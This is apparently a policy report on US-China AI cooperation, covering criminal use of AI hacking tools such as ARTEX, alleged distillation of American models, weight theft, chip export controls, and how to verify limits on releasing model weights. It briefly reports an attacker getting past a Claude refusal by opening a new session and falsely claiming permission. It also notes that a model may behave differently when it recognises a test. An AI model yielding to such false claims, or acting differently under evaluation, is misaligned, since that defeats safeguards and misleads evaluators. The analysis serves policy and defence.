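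A narrower version of Bessent's claim has much better support. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. It attributes this to their abilities, their low price and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Chinese models also dominated on the ten consoles that Check Point examined, though three had American models configured. Check Point saw safeguards interfere only with an operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, who then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

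Ten careless operators are a small sample. ARTEX also comes from China and is popular with Chinese speakers, who might choose Chinese models regardless of their safeguards. But public cases may understate criminal use of Chinese models. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products. American developers sometimes do, which makes their models more visible in the public record.

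American safeguards are not reliable either. The Gentlemen's associate responded to a refusal from Claude by opening a new session and claiming to have permission. An honest tester and a criminal may make the same request, so a developer has to know something about the customer as well as the request.

Cooperation could have achieved more at this stage than at publication. Much depends on whether attackers run downloaded weights or pay for a model as an online service. DeepSeek can cut off only its own customers. Some evidence points to paid services. Check Point could estimate a bill, and Help Net Security describes the other model that Vapor Panda used as "a second commercial LLM". If many attackers are customers, Beijing could require Chinese developers to check who wants help with penetration testing and to close accounts used to attack real targets. Washington could ask the same of American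 companies. Without a shared minimum standard, an attacker turned away by one country's companies can go to the other's.

Chinese developers have already begun to restrict their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without publishing the weights. In their account, these steps followed the proposed export ban, so pressure from Beijing may have mattered more than the dialogue. Attackers can still use the older models they have downloaded, but those will fall further behind as defences improve.

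### Stopping an attack in progress

Some intrusions took less than three hours from target selection to administrator-level access. In that time, officials would barely be able to agree on the wording of a notice to the other government, so the incident channel would rarely protect the first victim, though it could warn later ones.

The two governments could do more about the servers behind an attack. TechRadar reports that the attackers who used AntiFox ran it on machines rented from Alibaba's cloud business, and Datadog found many exposed ARTEX consoles in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong. If such a server were on Chinese territory, Washington could ask Beijing to take it down and preserve its records. A skilled group would soon rent another server, but the records could help identify the operator, and a small-time criminal might give up.

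Warning defenders takes less diplomacy. The FBI published its alert, including technical traces of attacks, under a marking that lets anyone share it, so Chinese banks could use it as easily as American ones.

Ordinary precautions also work against ARTEX. UA.News reports that many attacks linked to the tool exploited weak or known passwords and logins without a second check. Speed alone did not help much where stronger defences were in place. Before the ConnectWise break-in, Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 automated attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations, and Microsoft saw none succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The group succeeded by using stolen credentials that customers' systems already trusted.

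### Working out who was responsible

On 4 December, The New York Times reported that American officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching networks at several US government agencies, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the attacks involved ARTEX. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment.

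Beijing generally denies such accusations. Responding to an earlier CrowdStrike report in June, the Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking and fights it under its laws, and rejected what it called smears in the name of cybersecurity. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026) notes that the FBI blamed no government in its November alert. The accusations against state-aligned groups come from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the officials the newspaper cited.

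A shared tool makes such accusations harder to prove. Investigators often recognise a group by its software, but Vapor Panda and the attacker of the South Korean banks both used ARTEX, ran it mainly on DeepSeek and wrote in Chinese. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike treats Vapor Panda as an espionage group but believes the bank attacker was probably an individual based in China with no confirmed link to the state. Amazon's clues to the people who stole the keys were the language of their instructions, Chinese time zones, the choice of targets and the tools. An individual criminal in China could leave most of the same traces as an intelligence officer.

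The company that supplied the model could sometimes settle the question, because its records might show who paid for an account and what else that customer did. DeepSeek could, in principle, search for the requests behind a particular intrusion, as Anthropic did in the Claude spying case of 2025. Beijing is unlikely to permit a search that might expose Chinese government agencies. It would be better to ask first about the South Korean bank case, since the suspect seems to have been after money and Beijing would have little reason to protect him.

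## Distillation, stolen weights and access to chips

ARTEX operators chose DeepSeek's models most often, and DeepSeek is one of six Chinese companies that American security agencies accuse of copying US models through distillation. A developer can also steal a rival's weights, or obtain advanced chips that the rival's government wants to keep from it. Washington sees all three as threats to the American lead, while Beijing rejects the distillation charge and sees the countermeasures as an attempt to hold China back. All three are also proliferation risks, because a developer that gains a dangerous ability in any of these ways may then publish the model.

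### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer writes many questions, sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers. It then trains its own, weaker model to produce similar answers. Answers are most useful when they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. The stronger model can also write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes all of these uses.

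Distillation is cheap because it reuses solutions that another developer has already paid to find. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American laboratories now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries to solve a problem many times and learns from its successes. A distiller can collect the successful solutions without paying for the failed attempts. The article cites a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's own strongest model.

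The weaker model learns the skills demonstrated in the saved answers. It does not receive the stronger model's weights, and it may learn little about subjects the questions did not cover. Its developer still lacks the system that produced those skills, so it may have to wait for a competitor to make the next advance.

A distilled model can easily lack the original's safeguards. Filters and account monitoring are separate from the model, so copying its answers does not copy them. Trained refusals could transfer, but a developer that collects only solved programming problems gives its model no examples of refusing. Anthropic therefore considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original protections.

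A developer that distills a model can still add its own protections. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these topics. A company that can do this can also train a model to refuse to help with a bioweapon. GLM-5.2, from another of the accused companies, refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. So safety depends mainly on what a developer does before release, whether or not it used distillation.

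### The American allegations

Developers everywhere distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission. As early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American work. Lawfare writes that Google described one attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

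Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It does not sell Claude in China, but it says Chinese laboratories buy access from resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. The table combines Anthropic's allegations from February and September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) summarises the September allegations.

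| Accused company | Date of the allegation | Exchanges with Claude | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools and coding |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of tools |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million, May to July | Claude's reasoning, to train the Qwen models |
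| DeepSeek | September 2026 | Over 12 million in 14 days in July | Answers from Claude, partly to its own customers' requests |

The three February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts and averaged fewer than 700 exchanges on each. Alibaba's campaign used just over 3,500 accounts but averaged about 43,000 exchanges on each. The number of fraudulent accounts is therefore a poor guide to how much data a laboratory obtained.

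Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers believed they were using an ordinary Kimi model. Some of the exchanges contained sensitive information from multinational companies and people linked to governments.

The evidence for these claims comes mostly from Anthropic's own records, such as internet addresses and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the US government has since made similar allegations. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core" of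 these companies' development strategy. They believe that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. If so, a promise by the Chinese government to stop distilling would have little effect unless the government also restrained private companies.

Some of the models named in the allegations also worry cybersecurity specialists. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed UK AISI's simulated network attack that month. Moonshot replied that its gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. If Kratsios is right, Anthropic's work contributed to a model that anyone can download, even though Anthropic kept its own weights private.

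### How much of China's progress comes from copying

A joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen cite federal investigations into proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which are good evidence of extraction but weaker evidence of how much the resulting models gained from it. The report also finds that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies, which Washington could regulate without Beijing's help.

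Hindustan Times reports that researchers put the best Chinese models three to six months behind the American ones, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. This is one expert's estimate, but it suggests that ending distillation would give defenders some extra months and would not stop Chinese developers from reaching the same abilities.

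Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He argued that distillation lets a company keep narrowing the gap with its rivals but rarely overtake them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions another reported motive, to avoid angering the White House. Zhang's admission is more convincing evidence that distillation helps companies keep up than an accusation from an American competitor, although ByteDance may also be behind for other reasons.

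Chinese laboratories have also made their own advances. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading research on making models more efficient, and Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. The House committees could be right to say "much", but that does not mean "most".

American developers may soon provide a better test by making distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also charges for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation. Hindustan Times reports that these measures might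 cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

The company reported these early results itself, and it can only count the harvesting it detects. It also admits that the measures may not keep working. But if they do, and if other American developers achieve similar results, Khan's estimate implies that Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If the capability lag instead stays at about half a year, distillation probably mattered less than the House committees believe.

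### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the September advisory within a day. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry also accused American AI companies of abusing their market power by imposing "unfair terms" in their user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. Kendra Schaefer and Andrew Polk discuss this argument on the Trivium China Podcast, which summarises it as a claim that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice.

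The ministry has a point about double standards, since American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. But many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow distillation, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid it. The complaint about geographic restrictions is harder to dismiss from a Chinese point of view, because a Chinese laboratory cannot buy from Anthropic openly even if it offers to obey every other rule. American developers are also in an awkward position because authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

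Both governments have threatened to escalate. In July, Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, would be "on the table" for large-scale copying. A House bill would require the government to identify offenders and consider such penalties, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies under the pretext of distillation.

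### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about. The thief can also get around its safeguards, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. An intelligence agency might keep a stolen model secret, so only one more actor would have it, but a criminal gang could sell or publish copies.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, produced the security scale that most discussions of weight theft use. RAND identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from deceiving employees to a military takeover. It divided attackers into five groups, from amateurs with little money to the best-equipped states, and proposed a security level to stop each. The lowest level is ordinary off-the-shelf protection, while the highest requires measures such as isolating the systems that hold the weights from outside networks. RAND estimated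 that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, compared with more than 80 percent for the most capable states.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls for the middle level, to protect against organised cybercrime and malicious insiders. It says a developer could introduce them within six to 12 months.

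On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that she considers level 3 well below what they would need against a highly capable state such as China.

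Coverage of the assessments focused on foreign governments and suggested that existing protections can deter criminals. If Rosen is right, that may be too optimistic, because RAND designed level 3 to protect against organised criminals and insiders. A company that has not fully reached level 3 may still have gaps that a well-organised gang could use.

Anthropic largely accepts the criticism. In a risk report in August, it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers with advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company said it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. It also wants governments and companies to cooperate on the problem. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*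 reports that OpenAI said it has several layers of protection and uses AI in its defences.

Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen's list of measures includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting which employees have access. If only one company adopted these measures, it could fall behind its competitors. That is a good reason for the government to require them of every frontier developer, as Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, recommends. Washington could do so without negotiating with anyone. A Chinese promise not to steal weights would be a poor substitute, because no government lets outsiders inspect its intelligence operations, so no one could verify it.

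### Why chips matter

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. Developers need more chips to test new ideas and to run their models for customers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. American export controls are one cause of China's chip shortage, which RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) says forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions.

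Chip controls can also affect how much laboratories distil. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good training data had led some laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because doing it on a large scale requires advanced chips. Both can be true, since a laboratory with too few chips for its own research may turn to distillation because it needs fewer, but would distil less if it had fewer still.

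Older American controls mainly covered shipments, which left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips abroad. In January 2025, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described ByteDance as a leading customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule restricting large-scale renting. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will give companies from China, Russia, Iran or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

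The rule also covers customers that train models on a restricted company's behalf, so a Chinese laboratory cannot get around it by renting through a Singaporean firm. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, whoever the final user is, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

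Suppliers may have trouble telling when a customer reaches the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A company could perhaps stay below the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That would be awkward for training a large model, which needs closely connected chips, but practical for running one.

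Washington has been more flexible about direct sales of some chips. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is less advanced than its newest chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Washington has thus been willing to license sales of the H200 to customers in China, even though rented H200s count towards the new limit abroad.

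The rule on renting was due to take effect on November 19. Beijing had already accused Washington in September of seeking a monopoly on computing power.

### Smuggling and what controls cannot reach

American officials say Chinese developers have also obtained chips illegally, but the public evidence is patchy. In 2025, the House Select Committee on China said in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* that DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been" obtained by evading export controls. Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used such systems in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot's reported denial covers distillation but not the chips. Using chips in Thailand would also be renting, not smuggling, unless someone had brought them there under false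 pretences.

Governments in third countries can help clarify such cases. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a data centre reported few chips but used enough electricity to run thousands, that would be a reason to inspect it.

Chip controls can slow the training of new models and limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve, but they do much less about a model that is already public. At one byte for each of its 320 billion weights, GLM-5.3 needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, and a single server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes. The American limit is more than 90 times as large as that server. It also applies only to companies from restricted countries, so the South Korean gang that used ARTEX could have rented such a server without being affected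 by the rule.

Chinese chips weaken the controls further. Safehouse Briefing's *China Is Learning How to Be Behind* reports that DeepSeek adapted its April 2026 model to run on Huawei's chips, although it reportedly still used Nvidia's for training. The controls are therefore most effective at hindering training, the most expensive step, and least effective at stopping criminals from using the dangerous abilities that training produces.

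### Whether these disputes belong in the talks

Both governments have reasons to bargain. China's Commerce Ministry made threats over distillation but also offered to hold "constructive and professional discussions" through the AI dialogue. Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has also threatened the sanctions. The Treasury, which he heads, has more influence over chips than its formal powers give it. The Commerce Department says the November rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

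The licences could be the basis of a deal. Because the Commerce Department decides applications case by case, it could let a Chinese laboratory rent more chips abroad if the laboratory tested its models before release and kept the weights of dangerous ones private. The department could revoke the licence if the laboratory broke its promise, although it could not recall weights that had already been published. China would gain computing power it badly wants, and the United States would gain some influence over releases it cannot now prevent.

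Beijing would probably dislike such a deal, because American officials would be supervising Chinese companies. Schaefer thinks China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A licence that Washington could withdraw would also make Chinese laboratories more dependent on a rival, just as Beijing is trying to replace American chips with its own.

Washington might refuse too. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington told her stricter controls on chips and distillation would give the United States a comfortable lead. When she asked how large the lead had to be, nobody had a clear answer. If any lead feels too small, American officials will see every chip they concede as a loss, whatever China offers in return.

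The argument that Washington is wrong to try to end distillation has some force for the race between the United States and China but is much weaker for proliferation. Hindustan Times suggests that Chinese laboratories that depend on American models would slow down if American laboratories did, so the United States could pause for safety without China overtaking it. Ending distillation might push the Chinese laboratories to develop independently, as ByteDance is trying to do. But as long as distillation works, each new American ability is likely to reach open-weight models, and through them criminals, sooner.

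American companies could partly verify a Chinese promise on distillation by checking whether suspicious traffic fell. But Beijing would have to trust records held by companies it accuses of protecting their own market. Chips raise the opposite problem, because China could easily tell whether Washington had granted export licences, but Washington would struggle to learn what a Chinese laboratory did with the computing power.

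Protecting weights from criminals would be an easier place to start. Some Chinese developers now keep their best models private, as Alibaba did with its newest Qwen model, so they also have weights that could be stolen. The two governments could compare security standards and warn each other about gangs that steal or sell weights. RAND's list of controls is already public, so American officials could discuss it without giving away secrets. Neither country would have to give up chips or change its position on distillation. The two countries' intelligence agencies would probably object, since better security at a laboratory would keep them out as well.

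## Whether the two countries could hold each other to limits on release

Neither government has a rule in force that specifically stops a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. China has proposed controls on exporting some AI technology, while the United States relies on voluntary testing. For a mutual limit to last, each government would need a reason to keep its promise and a way to tell whether the other was keeping its own. A promise not to publish weights would be fairly easy to check, but promises about closed models would be much harder.

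### What each country has done alone

The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Binding? | Effect on the release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| China: proposed additions to the export control list | Not yet | Licences for the largest and best models, but automatic ones for open-sourcing |
| China: registration before export | Yes, since 16 October | Creates a record but sets no limit |
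| China: Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Yes | May not apply to publishing weights |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Advice to developers |
| China: weaker cyber functions and withheld weights | No, companies' own decisions | Limits particular models |
| US: Executive Order 14409 | On federal agencies only | Developers may offer models for testing |
| US: order against DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | On federal agencies only | None |
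| US: recommendations in the House report | No | None, though they would support more American open models |

China's export proposal is the most ambitious. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of exports that are banned or need a licence. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would ban exports of some tools that use AI to write malicious code or disguise it from security software, if the tools can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export certain tools for finding software flaws, or the weights and source code of the largest and best models.

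The ministry's stated reasons include non-proliferation. A spokesperson said such tools could threaten the "shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Bessent gave a similar aim for the talks in May.

But the proposal makes large exceptions for open models. Technology that is already public would be exempt even if it met the technical thresholds, and this would include ARTEX, whose code has been public since July. A company could also open-source a restricted model once it had registered for an automatic licence, so Beijing would know about the release but would not have decided whether to allow it. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technology, so a banned attack tool presumably would not qualify.

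The proposal also exempts online access, so a Chinese company could let foreign customers use a restricted model through its own service without an export licence. That is sensible for trade, and the company can still close a customer's account. But some ARTEX operators seem to have paid for Chinese models this way, and the new controls would not affect them.

A model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions: its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have met the first condition by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters, but none of the four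 came from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Size is a poor guide to which models help hackers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is below the 2-trillion-parameter limit, although it is among the best open models at finding software flaws. DeepSeek's models, which ARTEX operators used most often, are also below it. The top-ten condition might cover both companies' models, but ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that rankings often disagree. Companies could also design models just under the limit, or hurry to publish larger ones before the rule takes effect.

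None of the AI entries Akin lists concerns biological abilities. The biomedical part of the proposal would ban exports of techniques for giving pathogens new or stronger abilities, but it does not mention AI models that could explain such techniques.

For now, the only new obligation is for exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. The ministry accepted comments on the draft until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

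Beijing may also want the controls for bargaining. It added algorithms to the same list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets. A government that restricts exports for leverage might lift the restrictions in exchange for chips, but one that fears terrorists would have less reason to do so.

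Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba have gone further than the rules require by weakening their models' cyber functions or withholding weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method eliminates a model's risk. The companies could also change their minds with the next model, particularly if a competitor gained customers by publishing a more capable one.

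China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and it asks developers to check safety during training. But Poe Zhao, who analyses Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is only guidance. The binding Interim Measures let regulators examine training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China, but publishing a model's weights alone may not count as offering a service.

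Chinese officials seem aware of this gap. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. If those rules became mandatory and included tests before publication, they would do more to limit proliferation than the export list does.

The main American measure is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and credits his administration with removing it. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs agencies to build a classified test of advanced cyber abilities and decide which models are capable enough for special treatment. Developers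 may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Trump had cancelled an earlier signing event because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. A developer can refuse the tests, or take them and publish the model regardless of the results.

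In June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but soon lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the models' hacking abilities had prompted the controls. The department acted quickly without a new law, but Beijing could reasonably doubt that similar limits would last longer.

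The House report of 20 November concentrates on who uses Chinese models. Its 12 recommendations include banning them from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak. These steps could protect an American power company from a flaw hidden in a Chinese model, but a criminal could still download the model and use it to attack the company. The committees also propose a national programme to develop American open-weight models, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. That could reduce dependence on China, but the US government might be less willing to restrict open models once it has paid to develop them.

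### When both sides would have a reason to hold back

A simple example shows how much depends on the size of the gain from releasing a model. The numbers are only an illustration.

Suppose each country has a laboratory about to finish a model that could help criminals attack hospitals. If only one country releases its model, that country gains g, perhaps in customers and influence. If both release, they share the market and each gains g/2. Any release does harm h to both countries, because criminals can use the model against either, but a second release adds no further harm. The table shows the results when h is 3.

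| What the countries do | Results if g = 2 | Results if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither releases | 0 each | 0 each |
| One releases | −1 for that country, −3 for the other | +1 for that country, −3 for the other |
| Both release | −2 each | −1 each |

When g is 2, a country that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, since releasing would get it −1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, meaning neither side can do better by changing its decision alone. But mutual release is also stable. If one country releases its model, the harm will happen whatever the other does, and the other gets −2 by releasing too and −3 by holding back.

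If a country thinks the other will release with probability r, holding back gives it −3r on average, while releasing gives it −1 − r. Holding back is therefore better when r is below one half. Talks could help both countries hold back simply by convincing each that the other probably will not release.

When g is 4, each country does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both end up with −1 although they could have had 0. Reassurance is therefore not enough, and restraint needs a penalty. If a country that breaks the agreement is caught with probability q and then loses L, breaking it gives 1 − qL on average, so the penalty deters release only if qL is greater than 1. For open weights, q is close to 1 because everyone can see the publication, so even a moderate penalty would work if the other government actually imposed it. For a secret sale of weights, q could be very low.

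An outside developer might also release a similar model, with probability p, whatever the two countries do. Restraint then gives each country −ph instead of 0. A country that breaks the agreement still gets g − h, assuming the outsider's release does not reduce its gain. Restraint is stable only if (1 − p)h is greater than g. With h = 3 and g = 2, p must be below one third. If p were 40 percent, restraint would give each country −1.2, while breaking the agreement would give −1. Both might then release and get −2, which is worse for each than restraint. If g were 4 instead, restraint would be unstable even without an outsider.

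Chinese companies probably have more to gain than American ones from publishing weights, although the example assumes that the two countries gain equally. Open release has helped Chinese models reach foreign users despite American restrictions on Chinese technology. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, so a ban on publishing weights would hurt them less. China would probably expect something in return for accepting a ban.

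The example also treats release as a single decision. Laboratories finish new models every few months, so a country that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation on the next model, which makes restraint easier to sustain. If an outsider publishes a similar model six months later, the example counts the two countries' restraint as a complete failure, even though it gave hospitals six more months to prepare.

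It also treats each country as one decision-maker that knows the costs. A Chinese or American company may keep most of the profit from a release while hospitals and taxpayers pay for the damage, so it can want to publish even when its country would lose. The two governments may also disagree about h. For example, a power station operator in Ohio and a software developer in Hangzhou would probably judge the dangers and benefits of the same open model differently. Exchanging test results could narrow that disagreement, which is another reason to do it even without a formal limit.

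### How each side could check the other

The simplest promise to check is that a laboratory will not publish a particular model until it has passed certain tests. Testers could record the model's hash, a short string of characters calculated from its file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash. After publication, anyone could calculate the public file's hash, and a match would show that the laboratory had published the version tested. The laboratory would have to declare even harmless corrections, since they would also change the hash.

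A hash reveals practically nothing about the model. Inspecting published weights exposes no secrets either, because the developer has already released the weights. Inspectors can look for dangerous abilities and weak refusals, though their report might also help criminals choose which model to download. But neither check would detect a private transfer. If a Chinese laboratory sold weights to a foreign company without publishing them, the sale might appear in China's export register, which American officials cannot see.

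Agreed tests before release could detect a danger while a model's weights are still private, but a good test can itself be dangerous. A set of questions about making a virus spread more easily, with an answer key, would help anyone trying to do it. A cyber test that automatically scores attacks could also help train a model to carry them out. By sharing such tests, one government might help the other build the ability that both wanted to detect.

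The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the test's subjects and pass marks while keeping their own questions secret. Each country's testers would then question the other's models without handing over the full test. But a developer can record questions sent to a model on its own servers. If the testers ran the model on their servers instead, the developer would have to trust them with its unpublished weights. A jointly controlled computer might protect both sides if engineers from both countries could inspect it and it was not connected to any outside network.

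American secrecy rules would complicate this. The cyber test that Trump's order requires is classified, so officials could not simply give it to Beijing or explain exactly why a Chinese model had failed. They would need a separate test they could discuss openly. A pass would also be weaker evidence than a fail, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. China's own framework lists deceiving evaluators as a risk, so this would be a natural subject for experts from both countries to discuss.

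Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees. They could test a model repeatedly during training and notice if a laboratory withheld a more dangerous version from the official tests. But they would also learn how the laboratory trains its models and what it plans to release, which are among its most valuable secrets.

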